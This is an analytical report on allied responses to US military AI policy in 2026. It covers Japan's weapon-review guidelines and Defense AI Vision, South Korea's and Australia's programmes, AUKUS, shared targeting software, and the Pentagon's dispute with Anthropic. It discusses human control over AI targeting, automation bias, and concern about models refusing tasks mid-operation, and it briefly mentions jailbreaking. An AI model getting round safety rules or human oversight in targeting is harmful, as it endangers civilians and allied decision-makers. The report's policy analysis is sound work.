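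European companies give governments some independence from Washington, but they want sales as much as American companies do and have no particular reason to be cautious about autonomous weapons. In July 2026 Pribetich told the committee that Helsing had just raised €1.6 billion, which he took as a warning that lawmakers needed to set a framework. A government has more legal power over a domestic supplier, but it still has to decide what to demand.

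The US defence strategy promises "model allies" better access to arms sales, industrial cooperation and intelligence, which is the one way American policy could reward an ally for copying the Pentagon's approach to AI. But Washington defines a model ally mainly by its contribution and its defence spending, and Clapp and Engel note that the strategy contains little about technology. A European government can meet those expectations by buying more weapons, including ones developed slowly and tested thoroughly.

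## Japan, South Korea and Australia

Japan's defence ministry argues for adopting AI faster so that its troops can keep up with the Americans, a reason European governments barely mention. It drew this lesson in September 2026 from the war in Iran, and in November it strengthened its wording on human responsibility. South Korea wants AI to make up for a shrinking army, while Australia wants uncrewed aircraft and submarines to cover long distances with a small force. All three governments endorsed the A Coruña text that Washington declined, and all three were working on military AI before Trump returned to office.

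### How Japan reviews a new weapon

Japan's defence ministry published its first AI policy in July 2024. The ministry wrote that "AI supports human judgment, and human involvement in its use should be ensured," as quoted by The Decoder. It had no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It hoped AI would help the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, cope with a falling population.

The ministry turned this policy into a procedure on 6 June 2025, when defence minister Nakatani announced guidelines for developing equipment that uses AI. He cited new ways of warfare and the "rapidly declining population" as reasons for using the technology (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). According to Yamaguchi (2026), Japan's work on military AI dates from the mid-2010s but gained momentum with the 2024 and 2025 documents.

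The ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) sets rules for equipment that uses machine learning, mainly at the prototype stage. Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function that can destroy something. If not, the project is low-risk, and the office running it does its own checks.

Japan has been researching an uncrewed combat-support boat since fiscal 2024. Software that predicts when the boat's engine needs repair would be low-risk, but software that recognises enemy ships and passes one to a missile as its target would not. Software that steers the boat around obstacles is harder to classify, because it doesn't pick a target but could determine whether the boat reaches a firing position.

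The ship-recognition program would go through a legal and policy review before the project begins. Reviewers, including legal experts, ask whether the planned weapon could tell military targets from civilian ones, avoid excessive civilian harm and allow precautions before an attack. They also check that it is not a lethal autonomous weapon that works "completely without human involvement". If the project fails the review, the ministry cancels it.

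If the project passes, it counts as high-risk and moves on to a technical review by ministry staff who know AI. They look at it again at several points, such as before engineers approve the design, before tests and before the equipment enters operation. Their questions include:

- Can the operator step in at the right time and to the right degree?
- What stops the operator from trusting the system too much?
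- Can someone later check which data and algorithms the developers used?
- Have the developers considered data that resembles real operations at every stage?
- Is there a safety mechanism in case the AI malfunctions?

Japan's procedure is one of the most concrete any ally has published. It sorts projects with a single question about destructive effect. The question is easy to apply, and every AI function that affects a weapon's destructive capability goes to lawyers before the ministry has spent much money. Britain's JSP 936 is more detailed on testing but does not sort projects this way.

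### What the Japanese rules prohibit and where they stop

The ban on lethal weapons without human involvement is narrow. Under the guidelines, a weapon is unacceptable if it "does not involve an appropriate level of human judgment" and cannot operate within a responsible human chain of command. The quoted phrase is almost identical to one in Directive 3000.09, and the ministry defines "appropriate" no more precisely than the Pentagon does. If a commander ordered the boat to search a strait for an hour and attack only warships, reviewers could decide that the order involved enough human judgment, even though nobody had approved the individual target.

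The ministry has also made this part of the rules easier to change than the rest. It says the ban reflects Japan's "current policy stance" and that it will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan wants to follow. The other part of the legal review concerns existing law, which the ministry cannot rewrite. A Japanese government that wanted more autonomy in its weapons could therefore start by revising the ban, though it would have to explain the change after years of promising not to develop the weapons the ban covers.

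The guidelines cover research and development, so as worded they would not apply to a drone that Japan buys ready-made from a foreign supplier. The ministry decides case by case how to treat projects that had already begun. When the guidelines appeared, The Japan Times raised the problem that ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. The legal panel can stop a project, but its members work for an organisation that wants the equipment. Outside experts advise on the technical review only "as necessary". The newspaper also pointed out that reviewers depend on how much companies disclose about AI data they regard as intellectual property.

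The ministry wants the guidelines to speed up adoption as well as limit it. One of their stated purposes is predictability, since companies are more willing to join a project when they know the requirements in advance. British officials made a similar argument for JSP 936.

The guidelines also show how much Japan had relied on American work. The ministry described the Political Declaration as important international guidance and reproduced its commitments. It also based several of its checks on US testing literature. An appendix suggests tools from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. One is a nine-question test of how much operators trust a system, and another is software that detects when incoming data no longer resembles the training data.

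Japan published all this in June 2025, after Washington's diplomacy behind the declaration had stopped. Seven months later Hegseth ordered the office that produced the toolkit to bring its guidance into line with his memo. Japanese reviewers can keep using the tools, since most are open-source industry standards and the appendix offers them only as examples. But they can no longer assume that the Pentagon will maintain the toolkit for the purpose Japan had in mind. Japan was following American policy as it stood in 2023, and is now more publicly committed to that policy than the US defence secretary is.

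### Drones for the Japanese coast

The largest test of these commitments will probably be SHIELD, a plan to defend Japan's coast with layers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles. The ministry put 100.1 billion yen for uncrewed equipment in its budget bill for fiscal 2026 and wants to have SHIELD in place during fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028 (Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026), in *防衛力の変革の方向性②*). The ministry is developing and buying uncrewed systems for reconnaissance, targeting, attack and combat support.

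The ministry again cited Japan's shrinking population, saying the country must still be able to defend itself. It also drew on the war in Ukraine, where cheap, expendable drones have destroyed warships and bombers. Japan is an island country with a long coastline and few recruits, so it has obvious reasons to copy this regardless of the Pentagon's policy.

Human control would be hardest to keep during a landing, which SHIELD is meant to counter, because an invading fleet would try to jam the drones' radio links and many targets would appear at once. If Japan buys some of the drones ready-made, they may not have been tested under its development guidelines for how they behave after losing contact. The ministry could address this by applying the same review to purchases.

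In July 2025 Japan also took part in an exercise with uncrewed maritime systems under AUKUS, the pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026), in *令和８年度予算の概要*). Japan is not a member of the pact.

### Keeping pace with the Americans

American influence on Japan became easier to see in 2026. In April, three months after Hegseth's memo, the Defense Science and Technology Board published *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), a report on AI for command and uncrewed systems. The board observed that the United States had clearly set out a shift to missions that assume the use of AI, and that Japan was also speeding up. The board was an advisory body and did not speak for the ministry.

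The ministry was more direct on 4 September, when it presented an analysis of the US and Israeli conflict with Iran. It found that the Americans had made decisions faster by using AI to select targets and means of attack. Jiji Press's *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted the Self-Defense Forces to keep pace with American decision-making. In a longer version carried by Adnkronos (2026), an official warned that the two countries would find it difficult to cooperate if Japan could not keep up.

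This is the strongest evidence so far that the United States has made an ally hurry. But the ministry was responding to the way American forces fight, and it did not cite Hegseth's memo or Trump's memorandum. US commands relied heavily on targeting software before 2026, so Japan would probably have faced the same problem under a more cautious Pentagon. The speed-first policy makes the problem worse with each new American system that Japan cannot match. At the same time, the ministry said it must make the most of AI "while maintaining human involvement", as Adnkronos phrased it.

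The ministry planned to use this conclusion when the government revised its three main security documents. The cabinet had adopted them in December 2022, and they set out Japan's security strategy, defence strategy and plans for building up its forces. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the ministry said that conditions at home and abroad had changed faster and in more complex ways than the government had expected when it adopted the documents (Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026), in *令和９年度概算要求の概要*). The ministry wanted to transform Japan's defences within five years. AI comes first on its list of nine priorities, and uncrewed equipment second.

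The Japanese government intended to finish revising its security documents at the end of 2026. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026), a central principle will be "denial", which means convincing an enemy that its losses from an invasion would be too great. The documents will also cover new ways of fighting with AI and drones. News On Japan's *Japan Defense White Paper Highlights AI and Drone Warfare* reports that the annual defence white paper, published in August, had a new section on the subject, in which the defence ministry observed that AI had accelerated military decisions and described China's military activity as the greatest strategic challenge Japan had faced. Robson and Kusumoto (2026) add that the ministry wanted closer partnerships with technology companies and start-ups.

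### The Defense AI Vision of November 2026

On 27 November 2026, Japan's defence ministry replaced its 2024 policy with the Defense AI Vision. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi had said earlier that month that AI changes too quickly for a two-year-old policy. Jiji Press's *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov.* (2026) describes his aim as balancing "the rapid dissemination and enhanced safety of AI".

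Japan's Defence Ministry has made its wording on the human role firmer. Its 2024 policy asked for human involvement, whereas the ministry now says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). ABC Color's *Japón ampliará el uso militar de la IA* (2026) also presents the change as a hardening of the language. One would expect an ally that had accepted the adoption-first framing to soften its wording instead.

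The fullest account of the Japanese Defense Ministry's new AI guidelines, the Vision, is in 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026). The first of the Vision's five principles is that judgment and responsibility belong to humans, and the last is to introduce AI quickly and keep improving it, starting from the needs of the mission. The table compares the Vision with Hegseth's memo.

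| Subject | Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | Japan's Vision, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Deploy new commercial models within 30 days | Introduce AI quickly, with no deadline |
| Testing | Remove "blockers" | Test before use, monitor, check again after updates, be able to restore the old version |
| Human role | No requirement | People command, supervise and intervene when needed |
| Progress | Monthly reports on how fast flagship projects deploy | Changes in missions and work, not the number of AI tools |
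| Suppliers | No supplier restrictions on lawful military use | No excessive dependence on one company or product |

The Japanese ministry shares some of Hegseth's impatience. It wants to end a situation in which staff avoid AI because they do not know whether they are allowed to use it. It also refers to "data-centric warfare", which it associates with the American military. But it treats monitoring as a continuing duty because an AI system's performance can change after the system enters service.

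In one passage, the ministry says it wants to move beyond having people only confirm what the AI has produced. People should define the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to the risk and intervene when necessary. This could improve on a routine in which an officer approves a hundred recommendations without thinking about any of them, but it could also loosen human control in practice, because the officer might see fewer recommendations. French senators described the same move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

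Japan's defence ministry requires training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too easily. It says it does not want a command system in which AI makes the decisions, and it repeats that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. It also says commanders should be able to see, as far as possible, what information a suggestion is based on and how certain it is.

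How much protection the Vision offers depends on a plan the ministry has not yet published. The Vision contains no budget or timetable and does not specify at which stage of a mission a person must be able to intervene. Koizumi promised to draw up the plan quickly, based on the revised security documents, and to start immediately on whatever could already be done (VOV's *Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"*).

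The ministry also wants to be able to change, stop or replace any AI it buys, and to take its data with it when a contract ends. It does not insist on Japanese products. It wants more interoperability with the Americans while keeping its power to decide. These aims could conflict if the fastest way to work with US forces is to buy the software they use.

### South Korea's smaller army

South Korea's plans also begin with population. On 5 August 2026 the defence ministry told President Lee Jae-myung that it would restructure the forces by 2040 around AI and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems. Total defence personnel, including civilian staff and standing reservists, would fall from about 560,000 to 500,000, according to 세계일보's *하사 1호봉 연봉 4000만원으로 올린다* (2026). The forces would have fewer conscripts and rely more on technically trained sergeants, reservists and civilian specialists.

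The ministry will make these cuts in three stages, at a pace that depends on both the population and the arrival of new equipment. It also wants to raise the starting salary of sergeants and second lieutenants to about 40 million won by 2029. The army will have fewer recruits even if the equipment arrives late, so the government has a reason to move quickly that Washington does not share. That reason does not depend on the threat from North Korean drones.

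South Korea's programme started before the American change of policy. The country adopted a plan called Defence Innovation 4.0 in 2023 and opened a defence AI centre in April 2024, the law professor Park Jeong-in writes in 뉴스핌's *AI 시대, 국방부가 전투기보다 먼저 바꿔야 할 것*. The changes in 2026 were mostly in the scale of the work and the tone of its promoters.

In October South Korea's defence ministry opened the first of five centres where the armed forces will work with universities to test AI (오, in *국방부, 첫 '국방 AX 거점' 판교에 개소… "피지컬 AI 허브로*).

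| Centre | University partner | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Army, Pangyo | Ajou | Robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and transport |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, Yongsan | Korea University | Command and control with secret data |
| Army, Daejeon | KAIST | AI agents |
| Navy and Marines, Busan | UNIST | Logistics and other maritime uses |
| Air Force, Yangjae | Seoul National University | Automatic identification of targets |

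The Pangyo centre is the least controversial, because using robots to clear mines puts fewer soldiers in danger. The centres in Yongsan and Yangjae are closer to decisions about killing. Automatic target identification is separate from the decision to attack, but a pilot with seconds to act may have no other information on which to base that decision.

The ministry is also expanding the computers used for this work. In July it published preliminary specifications for a platform on which the forces can train and run AI with data up to the level of military secrets. 강 (2026), in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*, reports a budget of about 21.4 billion won and a duration of about 15 months after the contract is signed. The budget is far smaller than Japan's 100.1 billion yen for uncrewed systems, but it covers only the platform.

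In July, Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the AI institute at South Korea's state Agency for Defense Development, drew on the wars in Iran and Ukraine to argue that AI adoption was a matter of survival and that victory would depend on how quickly a force connects and interprets data (정 (2026), in *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*). At the opening in Pangyo, defence minister Kang Shin-chul cited Palantir chief executive Alex Karp's claim that AI was starting a new age of deterrence as the atomic age faded. Kang also said that technology helps an army to win only once the army has a clear idea of how it wants to fight.

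The Korean arguments are close to the adoption-first framing, but they come partly from an American company, and their combat examples are from Iran and Ukraine. They include no prominent reference to Hegseth's memo.

### The host of a summit without a finished law at home

South Korea's domestic rules on military AI are less settled than its diplomacy on the subject. The country's general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI used only for defence or national security, so the defence ministry wants a separate Defence AI Act.

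The bill was before the National Assembly's defence committee in September. It would help the military adopt AI quickly and set requirements for reliability and safety, according to 오's *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (2026). In October the ministry aimed to have it enacted by the end of the year, 이 (2026) reported in 파이낸셜뉴스. A Korean act would be harder to withdraw than the instructions Japan and Britain use to regulate military AI, which a minister can replace. It would also let the Assembly hold the ministry to its promises, provided the requirements for safety are as firm as those for speed.

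Park argues that South Korea has not properly settled who is responsible when a military AI makes a mistake or an enemy manipulates its data, or how to verify its safety. He would let software find a target and recommend an attack, but leave the final decision to a person. He also wants systems tested with broken sensors, jammed communications and deception, and a record kept of who approved what. Park writes as an outside commentator, and most of his proposals match recommendations his government endorsed at A Coruña.

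Both halves of the South Korean position are defensible. The country needs early warning of a North Korean attack, but it would suffer immediately if a system mistook an exercise for an attack. It therefore has more reason than most countries to want AI that is both fast and well tested.

Voluntary international rules do little to restrain North Korea, which voted against the UN texts and is unlikely to honour any such recommendation. But they give South Korea influence over how larger powers discuss military AI, and help it justify its own programme to partners and voters. They also commit Seoul to very little, which may be why it prefers a voluntary document in the Geneva talks.

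The ministry's other stated aim, similar to French policy, is "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computers that South Korea controls. The country has large electronics and arms industries, so it can hope to build more of what it needs than most allies can, even though its forces plan for war alongside the Americans.

### Australia's controls before launch

Australia's main statement on autonomous weapons dates from 2019, when it gave the Geneva talks a paper on its "system of control". Australian officials described control as a series of checks over a weapon's life, from design, legal review and testing to training, rules of engagement and an assessment after use. None of these checks has to be a person approving the target, which is close to the American approach.

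Legal review of new weapons has a firmer basis in these three countries than in the United States. Japan, South Korea and Australia are parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 obliges them to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, so the Pentagon would face fewer obstacles if it wanted to weaken the practice. However, a legal review cannot settle every question about autonomy, because the same weapon may be lawful in an empty sea and unlawful near a fishing fleet.

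Australian defence scientists produced a method for ethical military AI in 2021, with checklists for responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It was advice for project teams rather than government policy, so teams did not have to follow it.

The Australian government's interest in speed also predates the American memo. Its 2023 Defence Strategic Review concluded that Australia could no longer count on ten years' warning of a war, and called for fielding a "minimum viable capability" in the shortest possible time. This approach accepts a less capable product at first to get it sooner, much as NATO members later accepted more procedural risk.

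The Ghost Bat is an uncrewed combat aircraft that Boeing developed in Australia to fly alongside crewed ones. In December 2025 it destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile for the first time. With the radio links working, a crewed fighter supplied the targeting data and the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot.

The Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine for surveillance and strikes. In September 2025, the Australian government ordered dozens from Anduril's local subsidiary for 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Human control is harder underwater than in the air because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and a submarine may be out of contact for most of a long mission. It could surface or raise an antenna to ask permission, but that could reveal its position. Otherwise, people have to control it mainly through the orders they give before it leaves. Australia's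 2019 approach suits such a vessel well, unlike a rule that an operator must always be able to intervene.

Both programmes began before Trump returned, and the submarine contract came four months before Hegseth's memo. Australia endorsed the A Coruña text in February 2026, less than a month after the memo, which is the clearest sign that it kept its older commitments.

### AI and autonomy under AUKUS

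Australia works most closely with Washington on military AI through AUKUS. The pact is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under its other part, Pillar Two, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly develop advanced technology, including AI and autonomy.

In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States held a trial in England under the AUKUS pact, in which drones and ground vehicles from all three countries worked together to find and track military targets. Engineers retrained the AI models while the drones were in flight and passed models from one country to another. Later that year the three countries' defence ministers announced that their P-8A patrol aircraft would use shared algorithms to process sonar data from each other's buoys, which should help crews find submarines faster.

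These projects do not appear to follow a common AUKUS rule on human control. All three governments endorsed the Political Declaration, but each otherwise applies its own rules: JSP 936 in Britain, Directive 3000.09 in the United States and the system of control in Australia.

The differences would matter if an American team sent its partners an updated model for recognising targets. A British team would have to repeat its tests before using it, while the Americans might be working to Hegseth's 30-day goal for new commercial models. Australia would have to decide whether the update changed the weapon enough to need another legal review. The three forces could then enter an operation with different versions of the software and see different targets on their screens, or the slower partners could come under pressure to shorten their tests.

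A common test standard would solve part of this problem without requiring the partners to agree on a treaty or on the phrase "human control". So far the pact has made it easier to share technology than to agree on when each country may use it. Japan's participation in the 2025 exercise adds a fourth national system of rules. Its guidelines would classify a project by its effect on weapons, and none of the other three countries does this in quite the same way.

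### Dependence, distance and public disagreement

Japan and South Korea have not simply copied Hegseth's policy on military AI, despite their dependence on the United States. Both host American bases and rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and South Korea has a combined command with US forces. But Japan has written some of the most specific rules on human responsibility of any ally, and South Korea keeps raising military AI at the UN, although Washington wants to keep the subject out of the UN.

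Dependence on the United States affects these allies differently. Japan fears that it will be unable to fight alongside US forces if its decisions take longer than theirs, which is more a problem of equipment and procedure than of principle. Its defence ministry could leave its policy's wording on human control unchanged and still give officers less time to exercise that control. Australia faces similar but weaker pressure because it shares software and operating methods with the United States and the United Kingdom through AUKUS.

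Distance from the threat does not neatly explain the differences between the three countries either. Japan and South Korea are close to their likely opponents and have more need of fast warning and defence against drones and missiles, where a supervising crew can usually stay in touch with its equipment. Australia has bought a weapon that may be out of contact for much of its mission, partly because the most likely battlefields are thousands of kilometres away.

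All three are willing to differ from Washington in votes and signatures, but none has quarreled with it publicly. South Korea, which co-authored the UN resolutions, is the most active. Japan is more cautious in public but has written more of its position into domestic procedures. Australia usually supports texts that others have drafted. Its policy on autonomous weapons was close to the American one before 2025, so it has had few differences to defend.

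## How US policy reaches allied forces through shared systems and suppliers

US practice can change what allied officers do, including how fast they work, even if their government never agreed to the speed-first policy and keeps its own policy on human control intact. This happens when allied troops take targets from American software, serve in a headquarters under an American general, or depend on an AI model that Washington can withdraw.

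### Software, data and combined commands

US policy reaches allied forces most directly through shared targeting software. NATO's military headquarters uses Palantir's Maven, as US commands do, and Britain has its own partnership with the company. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven during the Iran war. An ally's rule on human approval applies to its officers but does not determine which of 500 vehicles the software lists first, which ones it leaves out, or how long a proposal stays on the screen.

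The Pentagon wants AI to make operations faster. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, it expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", NDTV reports. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would speed up the flow of information while keeping human judgment central to every targeting decision. An allied headquarters connected to that network would also receive proposals faster, and its ability to judge them would depend on how many officers it had.

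Pooling data can also make it harder for an ally to control how its data is used. For example, a Dutch radar, a British drone and an American satellite might all contribute to one picture of a border region. The Dutch government may want its data used for warning but not for attack. Once software has merged the three sources into a single marker on a map, the Dutch data is hard to remove. The Dutch could label their data before sharing it, but the labels help only if the common system preserves and enforces them. In the War Department's account of a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, Hegseth called barriers to data sharing "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers". He was talking about his own department, but an American engineer with a deadline might see an ally's label as a similar barrier.

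Errors also spread through shared data. An example is the American strike on the Iranian school, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that old data had apparently labelled the building as a military facility. An ally that used the same database would have had the same wrong label, however carefully its officers worked.

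A government may also be legally responsible for what it shares. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state that knowingly helps another to break international law can be responsible for that help. An ally that can't trace which strikes its data supported may not find out that one of them was unlawful.

South Korea has one of the closest military arrangements with the United States. An American general leads their Combined Forces Command, with a South Korean deputy. Seoul commands its own forces in peacetime, but in a war the combined command would direct assigned troops from both countries, under guidance from both governments. The two governments plan eventually to put a South Korean general in charge.

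One of its first tasks would be to stop North Korean artillery from shelling Seoul. If American software found the guns and chose a battery to fire on each one, some of those batteries would be South Korean. Seoul could influence the guidance beforehand but could hardly discuss every target. South Korea is preparing a defence AI law, but it would help only if it applied to American software that directs Korean guns. Appointing a South Korean commander would change who gives the orders, but the software could still be American and just as fast.

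### A strike with less and less time

In a hypothetical war, an ally has placed a rocket battery under a multinational headquarters. Its government has three rules for the battery:

- It may attack only military targets.
- It may not fire within 300 metres of an inhabited building unless two independent sources confirm the target.
- One of the ally's own officers must approve every launch.

An American system marks a lorry at the edge of a village as a mobile missile launcher and proposes that the battery destroy it.

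| Time to decide | What the allied officer can do | What happens to the national rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Open the original images, ask for a second source, consult a lawyer | A person checks all of them |
| 2 minutes | Look at one image and the map | She checks the distance but takes the second source on trust |
| 10 seconds | Read the label and press a button | She approves the launch without checking anything herself |

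With 20 minutes, the officer might notice that the best image is six hours old, or that the vehicle labelled a launcher has a farm trailer behind it. With two minutes, she can see that there are houses nearby and that the system lists two sources, but she cannot tell whether they are independent or come from two programs analysing the same drone video. With ten seconds, her approval adds almost nothing to the software's assessment.

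The distance rule would hold up best when there is less time to decide, because the ally could set it in advance. Software can block every proposed strike within 300 metres of a known house, provided the map is current, the ally has the right to set the filter, and someone checks that an update has not removed it. Other restrictions cannot be expressed as a number. For example, to judge whether civilian harm would be disproportionate, someone has to weigh it against the military advantage of striking a particular lorry on a particular day.

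The ally's lawyers would have reviewed the rocket's legality before the army bought it. Governments disagree on whether they must also review software that proposes targets but fires nothing. Even if the lawyers had reviewed the software, the officer could be using a newer version that they have never seen, given Hegseth's 30-day goal for deploying new commercial models. A legal adviser in the headquarters can assess the individual strike, but ten seconds is too little time to call one.

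An ally's formal right to refuse a strike can outlast its practical ability to do so. In multinational operations, a national representative can often stop that country's forces from carrying out a strike, which soldiers call playing the "red card". The ally would still have that right if its representative had only ten seconds to decide, but its control would depend on what the system does when she doesn't answer in time. If the system cancels the launch, the ally keeps real control but loses some targets. If the launch goes ahead unless she objects, her approval is nominal. A policy of "human involvement" could permit either setting.

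Refusing would also be hard for her, because ten seconds is rarely long enough to find a reason and the supposed launcher may be about to fire at her own side. If she did refuse, the headquarters could pass the target to an American battery. Her country would then not carry out the strike, but the villagers would be no safer.

More staff could restore some of the time for checking each attack. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. At that rate, a single officer approving every attack would have 86 seconds for each, while ten officers on duty around the clock would have about 14 minutes. A government that wants proper checks can therefore hire enough officers to do them, at least when the targets are buildings, though extra officers would not help when the target is a lorry about to drive away.

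### Allied bases and Senator Gallego's letter

An ally can be involved in an American strike without firing a weapon if US forces launch it from a base on the ally's territory. Britain and the United States agreed in 1952 that emergency use of American bases in Britain would be a joint decision. Under a 1960 agreement, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese bases for purposes other than Japan's defence. Both agreements cover whether US forces may use a base, so a host that also wants to know how they choose targets has to ask separately.

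In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that a hurried update of Directive 3000.09 could cause friendly-fire accidents and harm American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries. Governments might then restrict American access to bases and airspace. He also feared that an enemy could cause such an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

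Two of his six questions matter most to allies. He asked whether and how often the Pentagon had briefed them on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and what safeguards protected civilians there. He also asked about targets recommended by decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 does not regulate, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm.

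Gallego had asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he wrote, NOTUS reported that Hegseth's office had not yet replied. A Pentagon official repeated to NOTUS the department's assurance that a human is always in the loop, and attributed it to Directive 3000.09, although the directive is less strict. The assurance did not address what allies are told.

The letter, written by a political opponent of the administration, lists risks but cites no past accident. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he was less worried about an update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That is a fair point about weapons that fail in tests, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that works as the Americans intend but follows rules the host country would not accept. The question about briefings would still need an answer in that case.

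*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI was still short of staff in 2026. This gives allies that rely on American testing another reason to ask about that testing.

### Advice from a Pentagon in a hurry

Few allies could replace American military AI soon, as Stanley told a Washington conference on 8 September 2026. "They don't have the resources that we do," he said, adding that they also lacked American experience and scale, according to MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*. He was describing his office's work advising allies on which American mistakes to avoid, and he said it was seeing results with America's Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), several NATO members and several Asian allies.

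The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* argues that allies that learn military AI from Washington will probably end up with the same systems, suppliers and technical choices. The Pentagon has committed about $800 million to contracts with four AI companies, and no European defence ministry has an AI budget that large. But Ukraine, a much poorer country, has done well with cheap autonomous systems that it changes every few weeks.

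Advice on avoiding failed projects could save allies a lot of money, and Stanley did not tell them to buy anything. But someone has to decide which steps were mistakes, and Stanley told the same conference that doing things as the department always had was "the most risky course of action". An adviser with that view may tell a partner to skip a long test that the Americans found wasteful, even though the partner's own rules require it.

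### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over who sets the limits on a military AI product. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted to use its model Claude for all lawful purposes. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk. Rosen (2026), who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, calls this an unprecedented move against an American company. Anthropic's rival OpenAI had already signed a new contract with the Pentagon.

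American courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She struck down one designation and blocked Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. That order would presumably have affected European arms companies that sell to the Pentagon. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

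The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges cited tasks Claude had not performed for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted protection from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

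Allied officers would share the Pentagon's worry that a model might refuse a task in the middle of a battle. But an ally that used Claude through an American system also benefited from the supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons without having to negotiate it. If suppliers instead accept "all lawful uses", the shared product could allow a use that the Americans consider lawful but an ally's lawyers would reject.

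In March, Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed that contract negotiations, rather than legislatures or international forums, were deciding whether AI may kill without human oversight. It also called the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "hammer blow" to trust in American technology, when many countries already felt too dependent on it.

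The British government saw the dispute as a chance to attract investment from Anthropic. Officials at its technology department, with support from the prime minister's office, prepared proposals ranging from a bigger London office to a dual stock market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. They planned to present these to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May. The proposals would not bring Claude into the British armed forces or put the company's two restrictions into a British defence contract. It is unclear whether any ally has revised its own military AI contracts because of the dispute.

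### Losing access for three weeks

On 12 June, the day Gallego wrote his letter, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, DW reports, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government was worried about "jailbreaking" (using prompts to get around a model's safety rules), but Anthropic considered the problem minor, according to DW. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later.

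Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) points out that the order made no exception for countries that share intelligence or have defence treaties with Washington. French president Emmanuel Macron called the reaction in some respects "strictly nationalist", though he agreed the episode was a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance and said countries would be at fault if they did not diversify. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said Britain could not continue this way and remain sovereign.

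The reactions were strong, although the interruption was short. Allied politicians were alarmed that a single order from Washington could cut off a product they might one day rely on. The models had been available for three days, so no army could have come to depend on them, and none of the reactions described a military system that had stopped working. The order also had a different purpose from the speed-first policy, which aims to get AI to American forces quickly.

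A week earlier, in NSPM-11, Trump had protected American forces from a similar danger. He told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not protect allies that use the same product. Japan already wants the ability to change or replace any AI it buys, and allies could ask suppliers for a clause like the American one, but an American company can't promise to ignore a US export order.

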